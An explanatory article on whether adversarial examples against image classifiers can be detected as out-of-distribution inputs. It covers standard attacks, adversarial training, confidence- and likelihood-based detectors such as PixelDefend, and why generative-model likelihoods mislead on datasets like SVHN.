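# Out-of-Distribution Detection as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples

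## What are adversarial examples, and what is out-of-distribution detection?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers fit its parameters to thousands or millions of labelled pictures, then test it on others from the same source. A good classifier labels nearly all of these correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier get it wrong, although a person would see little or no difference. Out-of-distribution detection, which developed separately, aims to recognise inputs that do not come from the source of the training data, so that a system can reject them instead of guessing a label. One family of defences combines the two subjects by assuming that adversarial examples are themselves out of distribution,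 even when they look ordinary.

### Small changes, wrong labels

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define an adversarial example relative to a natural input x, one that nobody has tampered with. If C(x) is the label that the classifier assigns to x, then x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and C(x′) ≠ C(x). In the targeted version, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and needs C(x′) = t.

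How close an adversarial example is to the original picture depends on how distance is measured. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The L∞ distance (read "L-infinity") between two pictures is the largest change to any single number in the list. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. A common choice is an L∞ budget of 8 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale, about 3% of the range. The attacker can change all 3,072 numbers by that much at once. With the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, such a change has an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the 0.5 that a common L2 benchmark on the same pictures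 allows.

Two groups independently found adversarial examples in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) were working on computer security when they wrote *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (dated 2013 but put online later). Their attacker takes a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the version x with the lowest "malicious" score within a set distance of x⁰. Removing content from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding content is easy. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious PDF past a linear classifier.

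In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in work on images. For an image x, they searched for the smallest change r, measured by L2 distance, that made a network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied. On one small network that reads handwritten digits, adversarial noise with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every training image, while random noise of 0.1 caused none, so the size of the change explains little of its effect. A change computed for one network also often misled others, with success rates from 2% to 87% across the pairs they tried.

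In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such a small change can have such a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values shifts by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The L∞ distance is still only ε, but the effect grows with n, which is large for images. They argued that neural networks have the same weakness because designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train.

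### The standard attacks

Four attacks recur in experiments on detectors. All four assume access to the network's parameters, and the first two use its loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the network's output for input x gets further from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of full size in that direction:

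x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and clipping the result to stay within the budget. Many papers call it projected gradient descent (PGD), especially when it starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

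DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works, which leaves a detector less to notice. DeepFool treats the boundary between two labels as locally flat, steps towards the nearest part of it, and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score, or logit, for class i, and t is the attacker's chosen label. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target class pulls ahead of its nearest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches κ. So κ lets the attacker decide how confident the wrong answer will be, which matters for some of the simpler detectors.

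### Adversarial training

The standard defence does without a detector. Adversarial training fits the classifier to adversarial examples with their correct labels, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of (max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y))

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst permitted change δ. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the parameters θ on the examples the attack produces. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, using FGSM on handwritten digits, cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a harder test, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, Mądry and colleagues' model correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack.

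The second of those figures estimates robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run strong attacks, which give an upper bound. Robust accuracy has improved steadily, but adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified ("clean") images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8 reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% clean accuracy. The robust model therefore still fails on about a quarter of images under attack, and it makes about 13 times as many errors on clean images as the best ordinary classifier.

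Adversarial training also commits the defender to a perturbation budget fixed in advance. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, lost accuracy sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that value. A detector can be placed in front of an ordinary classifier without changing the classifier's accuracy, but it raises some false alarms.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

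Training data can be treated as random draws from a distribution, which makes some inputs likely and others rare or impossible. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes after training but the rule that links an input to its label stays the same. An example is a network trained on scanned handwritten digits and then used on photographs of house numbers. A 7 is still a 7, but the photographs look different from the scans, and the network was not trained on any like them.

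An out-of-distribution detector compares a score S(x) with a threshold λ. In the formulation used in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), it accepts the input x if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise rejects it. The paper calls an input out-of-distribution only if its true label is missing from the classifier's list, such as a picture of a fish given to a classifier of vehicles. An adversarial picture of a cat, given to a classifier that has a label for cats, does not meet this definition because it is still a picture of a cat. It may be out of distribution only in the wider sense that the source of the training pictures would almost never have produced that exact pattern of pixel values. This difference is much subtler than the one between fish and vehicles, so a detector that rejects the fish may well miss the adversarial cat.

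Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of abnormal inputs that it rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly rejects. (Some papers count normal inputs as the positives instead.) Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal input as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value near 0 means that the detector usually scores normal inputs as more abnormal than abnormal ones.

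The AUROC doesn't reflect how rare attacks are in practice. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% will catch 95 attacks and raise 4,995 false alarms in 100,000 inputs. For a system that handles a lot of traffic, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is usually a more useful measure.

### Confidence as a detector

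The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which it already computes as the largest of its class probabilities. The network turns its logits into these probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the value exp(Zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(Zᵢ) over all classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed rejecting inputs on which this confidence is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the phrase "out-of-distribution detection".

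The method works better than one might expect. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, it separated the test images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. But a single confidence value means little on its own. A digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, and the detector still reached an AUROC of 0.90 because real digits tended to score even higher. Many other detectors have appeared since. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently, and none was best in every case.

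That 91% has a mathematical explanation, given in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between logits grow linearly with α, and softmax depends only on those gaps. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. For almost every direction, confidence therefore tends to 100% as the input moves away from the training data. This result requires that no two classes have identical weights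 in the final region, which is very unlikely to fail after ordinary training.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover images, but the effect still occurs in them. When Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images for a CIFAR-10 network and then forced the values back into the valid range, the network still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%. Changes to the architecture can help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

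Adversarial examples, however, lie close to real images, and confidence fails to detect them for another reason. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, which tends to make the network increasingly confident in the wrong answer. Hein and colleagues measured this effect on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with a generous budget of about 25 colour steps. Average confidence was 94.9% on clean test images and 100.0%, after rounding, on adversarial ones. The AUROC was 0.034, so in about 97 out of 100 random pairs of one clean and one adversarial image, the network was more confident on the adversarial image. Training the network to have low confidence on noise raised the AUROC to 0.512, which is about chance. Rejecting inputs with suspiciously high confidence would not help for long either, since the κ parameter in the Carlini-Wagner attack lets the attacker set confidence at an unremarkable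 level.

### Treating adversarial examples as out of distribution

Biggio and colleagues had already noted that a classifier's score estimates how probable a label is given the input, but contains no evidence about how probable the input itself is. Where training data are absent, little constrains the score. A detector could supply the missing evidence by modelling the inputs.

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) turned this into a general hypothesis that adversarial examples, although very near to clean images, mostly lie where the training distribution has low probability, and that classifiers get them wrong mainly because of this covariate shift. The hypothesis would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same data would all have seen little from the same regions. It would also help defenders, because a detector that learns only what normal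 data look like needs no samples of any attack. If the hypothesis holds, such a detector could catch every attack, including ones not yet invented. Song and colleagues built their detector from a generative model that assigns each image a probability.

Early evidence was mixed. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. But Goodfellow and colleagues tested the related idea that a model trained to capture the inputs as well as the labels would be confident only on real data. When they attacked one such model, a kind of Boltzmann machine, it misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial digits. They left open the possibility that another form of generative training might do better.

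The hypothesis that adversarial examples have low probability must also hold for more than the examples that existing attacks happen to produce. For the defence to work against every attacker, there must be no x′ that is within ε of x, gets the wrong label and scores above the detector's threshold. Standard attacks search only for the first two properties, so their output is weak evidence about whether points with all three exist. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues described an attack that also searched for something like the third, using a term that rewards the attacker for moving towards regions dense with legitimate samples. The term made evasion more successful against their neural networks. On digits, it turned a 3 into a visible blend of 3 and 7. A defender would want this outcome, because an attacker who has to produce something that really resembles a 7 is no longer making a small change.

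### What the attacker knows, and what the defender does next

The value of a detection rate therefore depends on what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner, building on Biggio and colleagues, distinguish three cases. An unaware attacker targets only the classifier and does not know there is a detector. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters or the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute, and relies on the attack transferring to the real system. A fully informed attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and searches for inputs that get past both at once, which researchers call an adaptive attack. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, attacks using a substitute trained on 100 samples worked nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge.

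A detector should at least stop attackers who do not know it is there, and published results often show no more than that. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and found that a fully informed attacker could evade all ten. Considering such an attacker may look unfair to the defender, but it is useful because a defence that depends on secrecy is hard to rely on once it is widely used.

A defender must also decide whether to reject a suspicious input or try to correct it. Rejecting it only requires detecting that something is wrong. Correcting it requires recovering the right label, either with a classifier that withstands the change, which adversarial training tries to produce, or by purification, which alters the input to make it more typical of the training data before classifying it. For systems that can reject inputs, robust accuracy is replaced by robust accuracy with detection, which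 is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly when they are clean and either rejects or classifies correctly when an attacker has perturbed them. Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure, so a system cannot score well by rejecting everything.

Rejecting an input is useful only if something else can take over, such as a doctor who looks at the scan again or a second sensor in a car. Without a fallback, an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system may succeed even when the attack is detected.

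## How did Song and colleagues detect adversarial images with a generative model?

At the ICLR conference in 2018, Song and colleagues hypothesised that adversarial examples mostly have low probability under the training distribution, and that classifiers fail on them because of this covariate shift. Detection requires only the first claim to be true, because a defender can then ignore the classifier and check how probable each incoming image is. *NAPPure* (2025) describes this idea as the premise of typical purification methods, which now mostly use diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise step by step).

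Song and colleagues ignored the classifier when detecting adversarial images because covariate shift can distort estimates of its uncertainty as well as its predictions. Some earlier detectors relied on those estimates, and an attacker might exploit the distortion. Song and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, that a classifier cannot give reliable predictions for any input from outside the training distribution. On that assumption, the defender should flag every such input, whatever label the classifier gives it.

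To do this, the defender needs to know the probability of a given picture, which many image generators cannot compute. Generative adversarial networks, for example, produce realistic pictures but cannot compute this probability, as Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*. Song and colleagues chose PixelCNN, a model that can compute it.

### Scoring a picture one value at a time

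PixelCNN comes from van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*. It treats a picture as a sequence, which runs row by row from the top left corner and takes the red, green and blue values of each pixel in turn. By the product rule of probability, the probability of the whole sequence is

p(X) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th value, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them. This equation holds exactly for any distribution. The approximation lies in the factors, which a neural network has to estimate.

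At each position, the network outputs 256 probabilities, one for each possible colour value. The network is convolutional, so it computes each output from a patch of nearby pixels. Masks set some of its weights to zero so that each prediction depends only on earlier values in the sequence. Generating a new picture is slow because the network must predict the values one at a time. It can score an existing picture much faster, since all the values are already there and it can make every prediction in parallel.

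The score is the product of the probabilities that the network gave to the values that actually occur. That product is extremely small, so researchers take its logarithm and average over the values:

BPD(X) = −log₂ p(X) / 3,072

This is the number of bits per dimension, and a higher figure means a less likely picture. Van den Oord and colleagues explain it as the number of bits per colour value that a compression program based on the model would need. A model that gave all 256 values equal probability would need 8. Song and colleagues' PixelCNN averaged 3.0 on the CIFAR-10 test images, so it could in principle compress a 24,576-bit picture to about 9,200 bits.

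Small changes raise the score because they can replace likely pixel values with unlikely ones. Suppose the pixels above and to the left belong to a smooth patch of sky, and the network gives the true next value a probability of 1/8. That value takes 3 bits to encode. If an attacker shifts it by a few steps, to a value with a probability of 1/64, it takes 6. The shifted value also becomes part of the context for later values, which makes them harder to predict. One such change would barely raise the score, but an attacker with an L∞ budget can change all 3,072 values.

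A rise of 0.5 bits per dimension adds up to 1,536 bits over a whole CIFAR-10 picture, which makes the picture 2^1536 (roughly 10^462) times less likely under the model. Ratios this large are normal for data with so many dimensions. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) observes that the log-likelihoods of two models on CIFAR-10 images can differ by thousands. In the comparison by van den Oord and colleagues, a simple Gaussian model needed 4.70 bits per dimension on the test images and PixelCNN needed 3.14, a gap of about 4,800 bits per picture. A likelihood therefore depends heavily on which model produced it, and is informative only when compared with the likelihoods of other pictures under the same model.

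Most of the score also comes from fine texture. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) reached 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 with *PixelCNN++*, an improved version of the model. They then restricted the network's view to a block 11 pixels wide and 5 high above the current pixel, plus the 5 pixels to its left. The restricted versions still scored 3.07 to 3.11, better than the original PixelCNN, although pictures generated by a model with a similarly limited view lacked any overall structure. A model can therefore get a very good score while capturing little about what a picture shows. This may be an advantage for catching adversarial examples, since small changes to pixels disturb fine texture far more than the subject of the picture.

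Song and colleagues adapted the PixelCNN++ code. In that model, Salimans and colleagues had replaced the separate probabilities for the 256 possible pixel values with a blend of smooth curves, so that the model would treat values such as 127 and 128 as neighbours from the start. Song and colleagues restored the separate probabilities. They trained the model only on clean images, without any information about the classifier or any attack.

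### From a likelihood to a p-value

Clean pictures vary a good deal in how predictable they are. An aeroplane against an empty sky should take fewer bits than a frog among leaves, and neither is abnormal. To decide whether a score is suspicious, Song and colleagues ranked it among the scores of the N training images. Let T be the number of training images that the model rates no more likely than the input X′. Then

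p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

A small p means that almost every training image is more likely than the input.

The formula assumes that the input comes from the same distribution as the training images, which is the null hypothesis the test tries to reject. If so, the input and the N comparison images are N + 1 draws from the same distribution. When no scores are tied, the input is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest k is k/(N + 1). A defender who rejects every input with p ≤ 0.01 should therefore reject at most 1% of normal inputs. This limit doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the density model, though a poor model would miss more abnormal inputs.

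CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images. If 249 of them are no more likely than the input, then p = 250/50,001, or about 0.005. A defender with a threshold of 0.01 would reject this input, and one with a threshold of 0.001 would accept it. The p-value is the share of normal inputs that would look at least this unusual. It is not the probability that the input is normal, which also depends on how common attacks are.

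The added 1 counts the input itself. Without it, an input less likely than every training image would get a p-value of zero, and a defender would reject it at any threshold. Normal inputs occasionally rank last too, so the false-positive rate would exceed the rate the threshold is supposed to guarantee. *Exact testing with random permutations* warns against leaving out the 1 for this reason. With the 1 included, the smallest possible p-value here is 1/50,001, or about 0.00002.

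The symmetry is slightly imperfect in Song and colleagues' version because they ranked each input against the images used to train the density model, and training raises the likelihood of those images. The original PixelCNN averaged 3.08 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.14 on test images, so an average training image was about 2^184 times more likely than an average new one. A model that memorised its training set would assign low likelihood to all new images, including clean ones, and the detector would raise more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow. Salimans and colleagues warn that the model is powerful enough to overfit in this way, and they randomly switched off parts of the network during training to prevent it.

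The standard remedy, used by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, is to fit the score on one part of the data and compute the same ratio against held-out images. The guarantee then holds exactly, but only on average over possible choices of the held-out images, so a particular set can give a false-positive rate above the nominal one. With 10,000 held-out images and a threshold of 0.01, the true rate would typically differ from 1% by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

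In practice the shortcut did little harm. The p-values of clean test images should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Song and colleagues found them almost uniform. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) independently found that PixelCNN++ likelihoods distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from training images barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.506. The 184 bits are small compared with the differences between one clean image and another.

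The rank test has the practical advantage of working on a single input, so it suits a system that has to accept or reject each picture as it arrives. An earlier statistical test by Grosse and colleagues had also found that adversarial examples were outside the training distribution, but it needed a large batch of suspicious inputs.

### What the detector caught

For the main experiment, Song and colleagues attacked a ResNet, a standard type of deep image classifier, that labelled 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They perturbed test images with a budget of ε = 8, using random noise and the four standard attacks: FGSM, BIM (in ten steps of one colour level each), DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The random noise shifted each colour value by a whole number drawn uniformly from −8 to 8. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner have no fixed budget, so Song and colleagues clipped their perturbations to stay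 within 8.

All five perturbation methods lowered the images' likelihoods under the generative model, and the p-values clustered near zero instead of spreading evenly. The effect was strongest for random noise, FGSM and BIM. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the p-values still differed clearly from a uniform distribution, but more of the images passed as normal.

| Perturbation (ε = 8) | ResNet accuracy | How easily the p-value exposed it |
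|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | p-values almost uniform |
| Random noise | 87% | Easily |
| FGSM | 15% | Easily |
| BIM | 0% | Easily |
| DeepFool | 6% | Less easily |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | Less easily |

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) later replicated the finding on the easy cases with another PixelCNN, which averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on the test images. A threshold of 4.68 wrongly rejected 1% of clean images and caught 99.7% of images from a PGD attack with the same budget of 8. This is very good detection against an unaware attacker, and it shows that the finding does not depend on one group's model or code.

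Pope and colleagues worked out a simple case that helps explain why changes a person can barely see lower an image's likelihood by so many bits. In it, the density model is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points that can be wide in some directions and narrow in others. Starting from the centre, a change of a given length lowers the likelihood most along the narrowest direction, where the data vary least. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so fine speckle lies in directions where photographs vary little. Brightening the whole picture uniformly by the same amount would lower the likelihood much less, because photographs often differ in brightness. An attack that pushes thousands of values up or down in an irregular pattern will tend to produce speckle, whether or not the attacker wants it.

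The same reasoning helps explain the order in the table. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner make smaller changes, so they leave less speckle to detect. They reduce the classifier's accuracy as much as BIM does, or nearly as much, but they are harder to separate from clean images. Random noise reduces accuracy the least by far and is among the easiest to detect. Across these five perturbations, the likelihood seems to follow the size and roughness of the change much more closely than its effect on the classifier.

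### Random noise and the claim about cause

Song and colleagues considered random noise in an appendix. At a threshold of 4.5 bits per dimension, the detector would reject 175 of the 10,000 clean test images and 9,874 of the same images with random noise added. But the ResNet still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. Even if it labelled all 126 noisy images below the threshold correctly, the detector would reject at least 8,604 noisy images that the ResNet also labelled correctly.

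A better density model would not remove this problem. The noise takes each of 17 values with equal probability, so recording one value takes log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, and adding the noise to an image cannot reduce that number. Apart from the effect of colour values cut off at the ends of the scale, any density model must therefore average at least 4.09 bits per dimension on images with this noise, more than one bit above PixelCNN's average for clean images. Improving the model would lower the score for clean images and could widen the gap.

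The results of Serrà and colleagues fit this picture. They measured how far a standard compression program could shrink various images, and found that the likelihoods of models trained on CIFAR-10 followed the compressed size very closely, with correlations below −0.9. Images of pure random noise had the lowest likelihoods of all, and a PixelCNN++ separated them from CIFAR-10 images perfectly. In a further test they smoothed noise images by averaging over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. To a large extent, then, likelihood measures how complicated a picture is, and random noise makes any picture more complicated. (The same dependence causes failures on simpler images from other datasets.)

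FGSM and BIM need a slightly different explanation. The 4.09-bit argument does not apply to an FGSM perturbation, which is not random once the image, its label and the classifier are fixed. A model that could predict the classifier's gradients might in principle encode the perturbation in few bits. But PixelCNN contains no information about the classifier, so it has no good way to predict the pattern of pluses and minuses, and encoding the perturbation takes many extra bits, much as encoding noise does.

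The noisy images are consistent with the claim about location. They do lie outside the training distribution, since clean photographs almost never have that grain. But they are evidence against the claim about cause. If low probability were enough to make a classifier fail, the ResNet should have failed on the noisy images too.

Song and colleagues replied that robustness to noise comes from the inductive bias of the classifier, meaning the assumptions built into its design and training that decide how it behaves where data are missing. Nothing in the dataset guarantees this robustness. To prove the point they constructed a second classifier:

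- if BPD(X) < 4.5, give the same label as the ResNet;
- otherwise, give a random label.

On clean images, the new classifier gives random labels only to the 175 above the threshold, so its accuracy is about 0.92 × 0.9825 + 0.10 × 0.0175, or 90.6%. On noisy images, it gives random labels to 9,874 out of 10,000, so its accuracy falls to about 11.0%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Two classifiers can therefore have almost the same accuracy on clean test images but very different accuracy on noisy ones.

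The construction proves that test accuracy on clean images does not determine how a classifier behaves on other inputs. But nobody would train such a classifier, and the argument weakens the original explanation. If inductive bias determines whether a classifier stays accurate in a low-probability region, then covariate shift explains only why errors are possible there, not why ordinary networks stay accurate under random noise but fail under an FGSM perturbation of the same maximum size. Part of the reason must be that FGSM uses the classifier's gradient to choose a direction that increases its loss, and PixelCNN's likelihood contains no information about that gradient.

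A high score shows that something has disturbed the fine texture of a picture, and the cause could be an attacker or a cheap camera in poor light. Rejecting both kinds of picture is correct under the pessimistic assumption that Song and colleagues started from, because the classifier is not guaranteed to be right on either. An operator who wants to keep every picture that the classifier can classify correctly would count most of the rejected noisy images as false alarms. The reported false-positive rates do not include such cases, because they were measured on clean test images from the same collection as the training set.

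### Changes that raise the likelihood

In all of these detection tests, the attackers did not know about the defence. The results show the likelihoods that images from such attacks usually have, but not whether every adversarial example within the perturbation limit has a low likelihood.

Song and colleagues noted a related limit in their conclusion. They wrote that PixelCNN is sensitive in only one direction, since it can detect changes that lower an image's probability relatively easily but is less able to detect changes that raise it. The rank test has the same asymmetry. An input that is more likely than every training image has T = 50,000 and a p-value of 1, so the test treats it as completely normal, even if it looks odd. A two-sided test would also reject unusually high probabilities, but an attacker could respond by aiming for the middle of the range for clean images.

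Small changes can raise an image's likelihood. PixelDefend's purification step does this by searching for a more probable image within 16 colour steps of the input. After purification, the p-values separated attacked images from normal ones much less well, and the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images became barely distinguishable from normal ones. The classifier also labelled most purified images correctly, so they were no longer adversarial. But the purified images show that the detector accepts images close to ones it rejects.

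Attackers can also easily raise or lower the likelihoods that other density models assign. Pope and colleagues attacked Glow, which computes likelihoods through a reversible transformation of the image. With a budget of 8, they raised the negative log-likelihood of a frog picture from 1.6 to 150, though it still looked like a frog. They also altered a noise image to lower its negative log-likelihood to 4.2, although the value for such images should be very high. Any likelihood-based detector would flag the frog picture after such a large rise. The fall for the noise image is more worrying for a defender, because the attacker achieved it by optimising the likelihood itself.

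To evade PixelCNN, an attacker would have to raise an image's likelihood while keeping its label wrong. Song and colleagues expected this to be difficult because the classifier and the density model have separate parameters, so a change that helps against one is unlikely to help against the other. The replication tested the combination directly on the detector and found misclassified images with higher PixelCNN likelihoods than the clean originals.

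## Does low likelihood show that an input is out of distribution?

An image can have a misleadingly high likelihood even when no attacker has altered it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Glow gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 test images, when they should have been lower. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits on average.

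The whole distribution of house-number scores had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd pictures did not cause this. The same thing happened with a Glow trained on small greyscale pictures of clothing, which gave clothing 2.958 bits per dimension and handwritten digits 1.833. PixelCNNs also failed on both pairs of datasets, as did variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. Stopping training early would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows did not help either.

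The effect did not occur in reverse, since a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers. It gave new house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, only a third of a bit better than the model trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers seem easy for almost any model of photographs to predict, whatever its training set.

### What a one-sided test does with these images

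The rank test from PixelDefend rejects only unusually low likelihoods, so it would pass most images of house numbers. Serrà and colleagues scored such images with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.083, which means a random house number had a lower likelihood than a random training image only 8.3% of the time. The average p-value of a house number would therefore be about 0.92, compared with about 0.5 for a normal image. With that average, a threshold of 0.01 could reject at most about 8% of house numbers, and it would probably reject far fewer. Handwritten digits had an AUROC of 0.002, so the test would pass nearly all of them.

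The test's limit on false alarms still holds, because it concerns only normal inputs. A very low likelihood is therefore good evidence that a picture is unusual, but a high likelihood is poor evidence that it is normal.

### Data that sit inside the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in Glow, because its likelihood splits into two parts. Glow turns an image x into a code z = f(x) with a simple Gaussian distribution, and

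log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term measures how much the transformation stretches space around x. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the first term and much higher on the second, so the stretching seemed to explain their higher likelihood. But a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

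For that version, they expanded the log-likelihood to second order around the average image. If two datasets p* (training) and q (foreign) have the same mean, then

average of log p over q − average of log p over p* ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

where H contains the second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the mean and the Σ matrices contain the datasets' variances and covariances. Around a peak the log-likelihood curves downwards, so data that spread out less score higher. Summed over pixel positions, the variances of the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. With these values the formula favours house numbers for essentially any setting of the model's parameters. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

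The approximation is crude, as they acknowledged, and the derivation covers only the constant-stretch model and treats pixels as uncorrelated. But it correctly predicted that reducing the variance, by moving every pixel value towards mid-grey, would raise the likelihood of both datasets.

### The densest point is not a typical one

A related explanation is that normal data should not be expected to have the highest density. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2, so the centre is the densest point. Yet almost all random samples lie between radius 53 and 58, close to √3,072, or about 55.4. At that radius, the log-density is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats below its peak, which is about 2,216 bits, or 0.72 bits per dimension. The density at the centre is therefore around 10^667 times the density at a typical sample.

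Samples rarely land near the centre because there is so little volume there. Compared with a thin shell at radius 55.4, an equally thin shell at half that radius has a probability density about 2^1,662 times higher, but its volume is 2^3,071 times smaller, so a sample is far less likely to land in it. The region where samples usually land is called the typical set. Points in it have a negative log-likelihood close to the distribution's entropy, which is the average negative log-likelihood of its samples.

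Images may behave in the same way. A plain grey picture had the best score of anything Nalisnick and colleagues tried on the CIFAR-10 Glow, at 0.589 bits per dimension, although CIFAR-10 contains nothing like it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed a test that rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M images, it computes

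| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the model's entropy, estimated as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. It rejects the batch if the result exceeds a threshold set on held-out data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of about 1%, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. Batches work better than single images because averaging reduces the random variation between images but not the shift between datasets. But a system that judges images one at a time can't first collect ten that it knows are of the same kind.

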